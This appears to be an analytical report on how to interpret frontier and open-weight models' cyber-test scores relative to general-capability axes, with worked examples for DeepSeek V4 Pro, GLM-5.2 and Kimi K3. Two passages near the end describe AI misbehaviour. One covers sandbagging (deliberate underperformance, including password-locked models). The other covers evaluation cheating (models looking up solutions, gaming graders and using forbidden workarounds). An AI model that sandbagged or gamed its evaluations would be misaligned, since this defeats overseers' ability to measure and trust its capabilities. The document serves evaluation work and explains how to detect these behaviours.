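In the Cybench data, the highest rating among the four open-weight models is 1268, so a curve fitted to them has to be extrapolated to predict the scores of the stronger closed models. The table below gives expected scores and 95% prediction intervals from a line fitted to all 13 models and from a line fitted to only these four.

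| Model | Rating | All 13 models | Four open-weight models | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 10% (3% to 27%) | 10% (2% to 39%) | 20% |
| o1-mini | 1306 | 13% (4% to 32%) | 13% (2% to 53%) | 15% |
| o1 | 1335 | 17% (6% to 42%) | 19% (2% to 71%) | – |
| Hypothetical stronger model | 1435 | 39% (12% to 76%) | 48% (2% to 98%) | – |

The line through the open-weight models predicts o1-mini's score well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is inside the predicted interval of 2% to 39%. This is mildly encouraging for comparing open and closed models, though a score would be unlikely to fall outside such a wide interval. At 1435 on the capability axis, almost any score would be compatible with the prediction.

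The intervals widen for two reasons. With only four models, the multiplier t is 4.3 instead of 2.2. The term d²/S also grows with the square of the distance from the calibration average, because a small error in the slope causes a larger prediction error farther from that average.

More open-weight models would narrow the interval somewhat. With 40 models, the same spread of ratings, and a scatter of 0.5, the interval at 1435 would run from 19% to 78%. But the formula assumes that the log-odds continue in a straight line. It doesn't account for a change in units like the one above, which moved the expected score from 39% to 91%, or for a new kind of model, such as the reasoning models that made the SWE-bench forecast inaccurate.

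Adding older closed models to the calibration set extends its range and is the more effective remedy, as long as testers can run them under the same conditions as the open models.

### Repeating an analysis with another index

Repeating an analysis with a different axis can show how much the result depends on the axis. Gringras and Salahshoor did this in their audit of academic papers that test language models. For each paper, they compared the strongest model tested with the best model available at the time. They mainly used the ECI, then repeated the calculations with Arena ratings and the Artificial Analysis index.

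| Index | Median gap to the best model | Growth of the gap per year | Yearly growth relative to the median gap | Median gap to a stronger model of the same family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 10.45 | 4.07 | 39% | 12.63 |
| Arena rating | 94.4 | 28.8 | 31% | 111.9 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 5.0 | 6.9 | 138% | 0 |

On all three indices, academic papers test models that are behind the frontier, and the gap is growing. Its size is less certain, partly because most papers don't give test dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a model on the ECI, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

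The relative growth in the table differs a lot between indices. Each year, the gap grows by about two fifths of its median on the ECI and by more than its whole median on the Artificial Analysis index. Some of the difference may arise because each index covers a different subset of the papers.

The gap within model families is zero on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, it had to be positive, because Gringras and Salahshoor only counted papers where a sibling model had a higher ECI. They don't explain the zero, but 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in the ECI analysis involve GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so a tie between those two models might be enough to produce it.

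A median over thousands of papers keeps its sign much more easily than the residual of one model does. The papers' models are often far behind the frontier, so moving them a few points rarely changes which model is ahead. Errors in individual positions also partly cancel in a large sample. A residual depends on the exact position of one model and is often small enough for a shift of a few points to reverse its sign.

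The agreement between the ECI and Arena ratings shows how large such shifts can be. Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.934 across 53 models, which is high. If ECI values have a standard deviation of 10 points, predicting them from Arena ratings still leaves a typical error of

10 × √(1 − 0.934²) = 3.6 points

On a dangerous-capability test with a slope of 0.1 log-odds per ECI point, a 3.6-point difference raises the expected score from 50% to 59%. A model that scored 55% would be 5 percentage points above its expected score on one index and 4 below it on the other.

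## What a residual shows, and how it moves with the axis

A residual can be large because either the observed score or the expected score is inaccurate. The expected score depends on the model's position on the axis, and therefore on which benchmarks define it.

### Standardised residuals

A residual of ten percentage points is more significant at some expected scores than at others. A model that scores 20% when its expected score is 10% has log-odds 0.81 higher than expected, while one that scores 60% when its expected score is 50% has log-odds only 0.41 higher. Ten points are also less remarkable if the calibration models are widely scattered around the curve.

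A standardised residual allows for both. It is the gap in log-odds, divided by the typical error of a prediction for one new model:

z = (logit(observed) − logit(expected)) / (s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S))

The denominator comes from the formula for the prediction interval, with the same symbols but without the multiplier t.

The Cybench line fitted to Pimpale and colleagues' data predicts a score of 10% for a new model with an Arena rating of 1284. If the model scores 20%, z is 0.79/0.53, or 1.5. With 13 calibration models, about one in six ordinary models would fall at least that far above or below the line.

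### Why the observed score cancels

Suppose a model scores y on the test. Axis A gives it an expected score of f(A), and axis B gives it f(B). The change in the residual when we switch from A to B is

(y − f(B)) − (y − f(A)) = f(A) − f(B)

The difference between a model's residuals on two axes depends only on the two expected scores. If those are 34% and 49.5%, the residuals differ by 15.5 points whether the model scored 5% or 95%. Settling a disagreement between the axes therefore requires better evidence about the model's general capability or about the curve, not another run of the dangerous-capability test.

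If the curve stays the same and only the model's position changes, the residual in log-odds changes by the slope times the distance moved. Residuals on steep tests are therefore the most sensitive to the choice of axis. For standardised residuals this is only approximate, because the denominator usually changes too.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro has enough data for a small worked example. The dangerous-capability test is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Three closed models form the calibration set:

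| Model | Position on CAISI's scale | Score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 32% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 | 46% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 | 71% | 70% |

The least-squares line through the log-odds is

logit(expected score) = −0.01 + 0.32 × (position − 1003) / 100

CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, where the line gives an expected score of 34%. The model scored 32%, so its residual is −2 points. But on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model is about level with Opus 4.6. At Opus 4.6's position, the expected score is 49.5% and the residual becomes −17.5 points.

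The standardised residuals are −0.4 and −3.7. The second would normally be a strong signal, but fitting the line uses up two of the three data points, which leaves only one to estimate the scatter. A standardised residual therefore has to exceed 12.7 in size, not about 2, to be significant at the 95% level. The prediction interval at Opus 4.6's position runs from 7% to 93%.

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's 32% from a subset of the challenges with its item response model, so it is not an ordinary test result either. If that estimate drew on DeepSeek's overall position, it would be pulled towards the score that position implies, and part of the good agreement at 800 would be automatic. The observed score would then depend on the axis and no longer cancel exactly.

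Cyber tasks also make up a fifth of the weight on CAISI's scale, which shrinks residuals somewhat. To check the placement without them, we can use CAISI's results in software engineering, natural sciences and mathematics, where all four models have scores. With equal weight on each subject, GPT-5.4 mini averages 76.4%, DeepSeek 79.1%, Opus 4.6 81.6% and GPT-5.5 88.4%. A line fitted on these averages gives DeepSeek an expected cyber score of 40%.

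That placement may still be too high, because it leaves out the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek scored 17 points below Opus 4.6. CAISI has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini. On the private PortBench test, DeepSeek's 44% is a sixth of the way from GPT-5.4 mini's 41% to Opus 4.6's 60%, which gives it a lower position of about 788 on CAISI's scale.

Epoch AI provides another axis, with an ECI of 149.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, 149.7 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 155.6 for Opus 4.6 and 158.6 for GPT-5.5. These are the results for all five placements:

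| How DeepSeek V4 Pro is placed | Expected score | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 32% | 0 |
| PortBench only | 33% | −1 |
| CAISI's scale | 34% | −2 |
| Average of software, science and mathematics | 40% | −8 |
| Level with Opus 4.6, as on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | 49.5% | −17.5 |

Most of the evidence favours a small residual. The large one depends on trusting benchmarks that the developer selected. But even the ECI estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval for DeepSeek from 146.9 to 156.9. Across that interval, the expected score rises from 23% to 60%, and the residual falls from +9 to −28 percentage points.

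### GLM-5.2

The sign of GLM-5.2's residual depends on the axis. In CAISI's assessment, the model matched GPT-5.2 overall and matched Opus 4.6, a later model, in cyber. Frontier models' cyber skills were improving quickly between those two releases, so the expected cyber level for a model with GPT-5.2's general level was probably below Opus 4.6's, which makes GLM-5.2's residual positive.

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.2 is close to Opus 4.8 at coding, which implies a higher position on the axis. If we take Opus 4.8's scores as the expected ones, GLM-5.2 scores lower than expected on both of CAISI's current cyber tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

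| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 48.4% | −9.1 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | −16.7 |

The standard errors are about 3 points for each score on CTF-Archive-Diamond and 1 point on ExploitBench, so chance could explain part of the difference on the first benchmark but not on the second. But Z.ai's claim was only about coding, so using it to set the model's general-capability position is generous to the model.

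For such disagreements, it is useful to find the position at which the residual would be zero. GLM-5.2's CTF-Archive-Diamond score of 39.3% corresponds to an ECI of 151.7 on the ECI line fitted to the three closed models. Any axis that places GLM-5.2 higher than that gives it a negative residual. Epoch AI estimates its ECI at 152.7, which gives a residual of −4, but the 90% interval of 149.0 to 159.7 includes 151.7, so the sign of the residual is unknown.

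By the same calculation, the closed model Opus 4.8, with an ECI of 158.3, has an expected CTF-Archive-Diamond score of 65%. It scored 48.4%, which is 16 points too low and a larger shortfall than either open-weight model has on the ECI. This may be because GPT-5.5, which sets the top end of the line, is unusually strong on this benchmark. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored only about 3 points below GPT-5.5's 40.7%.

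The residual's sign also depends on the test, even when the axis stays fixed. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow cyber tasks. On "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which has an ECI of 149.6. GLM-5.2's ECI lies between those of the two Claude models, so it did better than expected on the narrow tasks and worse than expected on the long attack.

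DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar split. It was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, as its ECI would suggest, but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated network. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also points out that a model may stall on the network because it lacks a particular cyber skill or can't keep a long plan going.

### Kimi K3

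Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 seems at first to be the clearest case of a low residual. When it came out in July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on its index, third behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average of the leading US models at 76%.

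The expected score should come from models at Kimi K3's own general level, so the 44-point gap isn't a residual, because it was measured against the US models with the strongest cyber skills. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are at Kimi K3's general level, scored 38.1% and 40.7% in CAISI's earlier assessment, which makes the residual a shortfall of 6 to 9 points.

The residual also depends on the axis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) first estimated Kimi K3's ECI at 158.3 from its Artificial Analysis score, then computed it directly as 155.5 when benchmark results became available. To see how this difference changes the residual, we can fit a line to the four models in CAISI's July assessment that have both an ExploitBench score and an ECI value: GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, for which scaling01 derived an ECI of 161.

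| Kimi K3's position | Expected ExploitBench score | Observed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 158.3, from its Artificial Analysis score | 41% | 32% | −9 |
| 155.5, computed from benchmarks | 30% | 32% | +2 |

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in one assessment and 24.4% in the other, so the two may not have used identical conditions. Subtracting 3 points from Kimi K3's score to allow for this would give residuals of about −12 and −1. The −1 is on the ECI, where there would then be hardly any shortfall to explain.

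An average score can still hide a weakness at the most serious step, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this in 41 attempts, while the leading US models did so in 20 of 41 on average. A model can score 32% through partial credit for earlier steps, so Kimi K3's residual for full exploits alone might well be negative. Calculating it would require counts of full exploits for models at Kimi K3's general level.

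Results on other cyber tests are also mixed. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had seen solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. The model solved none on FrontierCyber, which involves finding flaws in real systems.

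### What can cause a low residual

A low residual can have at least eight causes, and the number alone can't tell them apart. Each calls for a different further test:

| Cause | Further test, and the result that points to this cause |
|---|---|
| Inflated general scores | Place the model using private benchmarks only. The residual shrinks. |
| Weak elicitation | Give all models better tools and more tokens. This model gains more than the others. |
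| Refusals | Test a version with its refusals removed. The score rises with the same tools. |
| Filtered training data | Ask that version basic questions on the subject. It lacks the knowledge. |
| Specialisation elsewhere | Use a closely related skill, such as programming, as the axis. The residual disappears. |
| Chance | Run new tasks of the same kind. The residual moves back towards zero. |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ask the same questions with and without a sign that the test is about danger. The score drops when the sign is there. |
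| Under-reporting | Have outsiders repeat the developer's test. They get a higher score. |

Inflated general scores are a plausible explanation for DeepSeek's residual of −17.5. The model trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and by slightly more on two private tests of harmless skills: 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. If its weakness were specific to cyberattacks, it should have kept up on the harmless tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark, a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot similarly tuned Kimi K3 to common benchmarks at the expense of broader skill, though he offers this as an impression.

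Weak elicitation is harder to rule out. UK AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune the tools for them. One check is to raise the token budget until scores stop rising, and another is to read the transcripts. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 of them and found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can look like a lack of ability in the final score.

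For refusals, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, recommend testing each model both with and without its safety measures. The residual then splits into two parts:

observed − expected = (observed − score without refusals) + (score without refusals − expected)

Suppose a model's expected score is 40%, and it scores 12% as released and 38% with its refusals removed. Refusals account for 26 of the 28 points it falls short, and everything else accounts for 2. The calibration models should also be versions that don't refuse, so that the expected score is comparable.

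Refusals probably don't explain GLM-5.2's low ExploitBench score, since the model never refused in the ten tasks CAISI checked. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's narrow tasks, mainly those that involved taking apart a compiled program, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. CAISI left the closed models' trained-in refusals in place, so they could be a reason for Opus 4.8's shortfall on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

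Developers may also weaken a skill on purpose. Anthropic says it experimented with selectively reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. If this worked, the model should have a low residual on cyber tests, and that would not be suspicious. It would matter more how easily someone could restore the skill with extra training. Outsiders can test this directly on open-weight models.

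Missing training data could have the same effect by accident. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The article suggests that these outputs would contain little about advanced cyberattacks because Anthropic blocks such requests. The explanation is reasonable, but the gap it addresses nearly vanishes when the ECI is the axis, and the article gives no direct evidence of what was in the training data.

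Specialisation outside cyber is closely related to the Claude pattern of strong agent skills and weaker mathematics. A general axis averages over such strengths, so a model that excels at office work and images would have a higher expected cyber score than its programming skill justifies. Chance matters most on tests with few attempts. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

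Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, means that a model scores below its ability because its training or instructions favour a low score. Researchers have mostly studied it in models they trained or prompted to do it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some of the test models perform properly only when given a password. Testing with the password proves that these models have the ability, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't have a password.

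*Propensities Please* (2026) compares a model with itself instead. The researchers gave each model the same questions with and without a note that called the task a dangerous-capability evaluation. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without the note. The model would get some of these wrong on a second run without the note, so any drop in accuracy with the note has to be compared with the drop on such a run. This design has the advantage of not requiring a general-capability axis.

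Multiple-choice tests allow one more check. Random guessing on 100 four-option questions should give about 25 right answers, and gives 16 or fewer only about 2% of the time. A score far below chance suggests that the model identified the right answers and avoided them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour an answer position instead of avoiding the right answer, so their scores need not fall below chance. The check also doesn't work for hacking tasks, because guessing scores zero and no model can score lower.

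Under-reporting usually leaves a gap in the data rather than a low residual. None of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covers cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, according to scaling01, and Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2. Both models have residuals only because outsiders ran the tests. A developer that does publish a score could still choose a weak set-up, so repeating the test is informative.

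### What can cause a high residual

A high residual may reflect a real and worrying strength, for instance if the developer trained the model heavily on security work. It may also come from placing the model too low on the axis, from better elicitation than the calibration models had, or from chance. The further tests are largely the same as for low residuals.

Cheating is another possibility. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where a model finds the answer to a task, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring. Models in its tests looked up walkthroughs of hacking challenges online and crashed servers with generic attacks instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On Cybench, CAISI had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file that agents could open.

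Such shortcuts are common enough to check for routinely. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a UK AISI study used workarounds or forbidden actions on cyber tasks. CAISI looks for cheating in large numbers of transcripts by having language models review them against a list of known problems for each benchmark. If removing the suspect solutions brings the score back to the curve, the residual came from cheating. If it doesn't, the next step is to test the model on new tasks without internet access.

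### How many flags to expect by chance

Evaluators who check many models on many tests will find large residuals even if nothing is wrong. Suppose they compute standardised residuals for 40 models on 5 tests and flag every one beyond two standard deviations. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, 4.55% of them will be that large by chance:

40 × 5 × 0.0455 = 9.1 flags

About half of the nine flags will be low and half high. If a model's residuals on different tests are correlated, the expected number of flags stays the same, but they cluster on fewer models. A small calibration set leads to more flags because the scatter is uncertain. With 13 calibration models, as in the Cybench example, about 7% of ordinary residuals exceed two standard deviations, which gives 14 flags.

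False alarms can easily outnumber real problems. If 4 of the 200 residuals have a special cause that shifts them by three standard deviations, the threshold will flag about 3 of them, along with 9 that have no special cause. Only about a quarter of the flags would be worth pursuing.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses many more real shifts. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 200 below about 5%, the threshold has to be 3.7 standard deviations. A model with a true shift of two standard deviations would be flagged about half the time under the original rule, but only 5% of the time under the stricter one. A low residual may be the only sign that a test missed something dangerous, so it is better to keep the looser threshold and follow up each flag with a quick check, such as reading transcripts.

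### Acting only on flags that persist

Acting only on flags that appear on several axes also reduces false alarms. This rule would exclude the flags on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose residual is large only when its own developer's benchmarks determine its position, and on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose residuals change sign between axes. It works well for removing flags caused by an error in one axis, such as a missing score or an overweighted subject.

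Checking residuals on several axes is much less effective against chance in the dangerous-capability test. The observed score is the same on every axis, so a lucky or unlucky result affects the residual on all of them. Suppose shared causes like this account for 80% of the variance of each residual, and independent errors in the axes account for the rest. The 9 false alarms would then fall to about 4 with two axes and to between 2 and 3 with three. If the residuals were completely independent, two axes would remove nearly all the false alarms.

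Requiring a flag on both axes moderately increases the number of missed cases. Under the same assumptions, a model with a true shift of 2.5 standard deviations would be flagged 69% of the time on one axis and 60% of the time on both. The rule is therefore worth using, as long as evaluators retest the remaining flagged models on new tasks before drawing conclusions.

The rule fails when the axes share contaminated benchmarks. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of difficult academic questions, are part of both CAISI's overall scale and scaling01's ECI estimate for Kimi K3. If questions from a shared benchmark leak into a model's training data, the model moves up on every axis that uses that benchmark.

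Suppose half the weight on each of three axes comes from the same leaked benchmarks, and the leak makes a model look 6 ECI points stronger on them. The model's position then rises by 3 points on all three axes. At the slope of the CTF-Archive-Diamond line on the ECI, this raises its expected score from 34% to 45%. The model now has a false residual of −11 percentage points on every axis, and the three residuals agree only because the same leak affects all of them.

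At least one axis should therefore use only private benchmarks that the others don't include. This axis will be noisier. DeepSeek's PortBench score has a standard error of 5.4 points, equivalent to about 70 points on CAISI's scale and 5 percentage points in the expected cyber score. That is still precise enough to cast doubt on a residual of −17.5.

A private axis can't help if the dangerous-capability test itself has leaked, because the inflated score would produce a high residual on every axis. Finding the reason would require reading transcripts or testing the model on new tasks.
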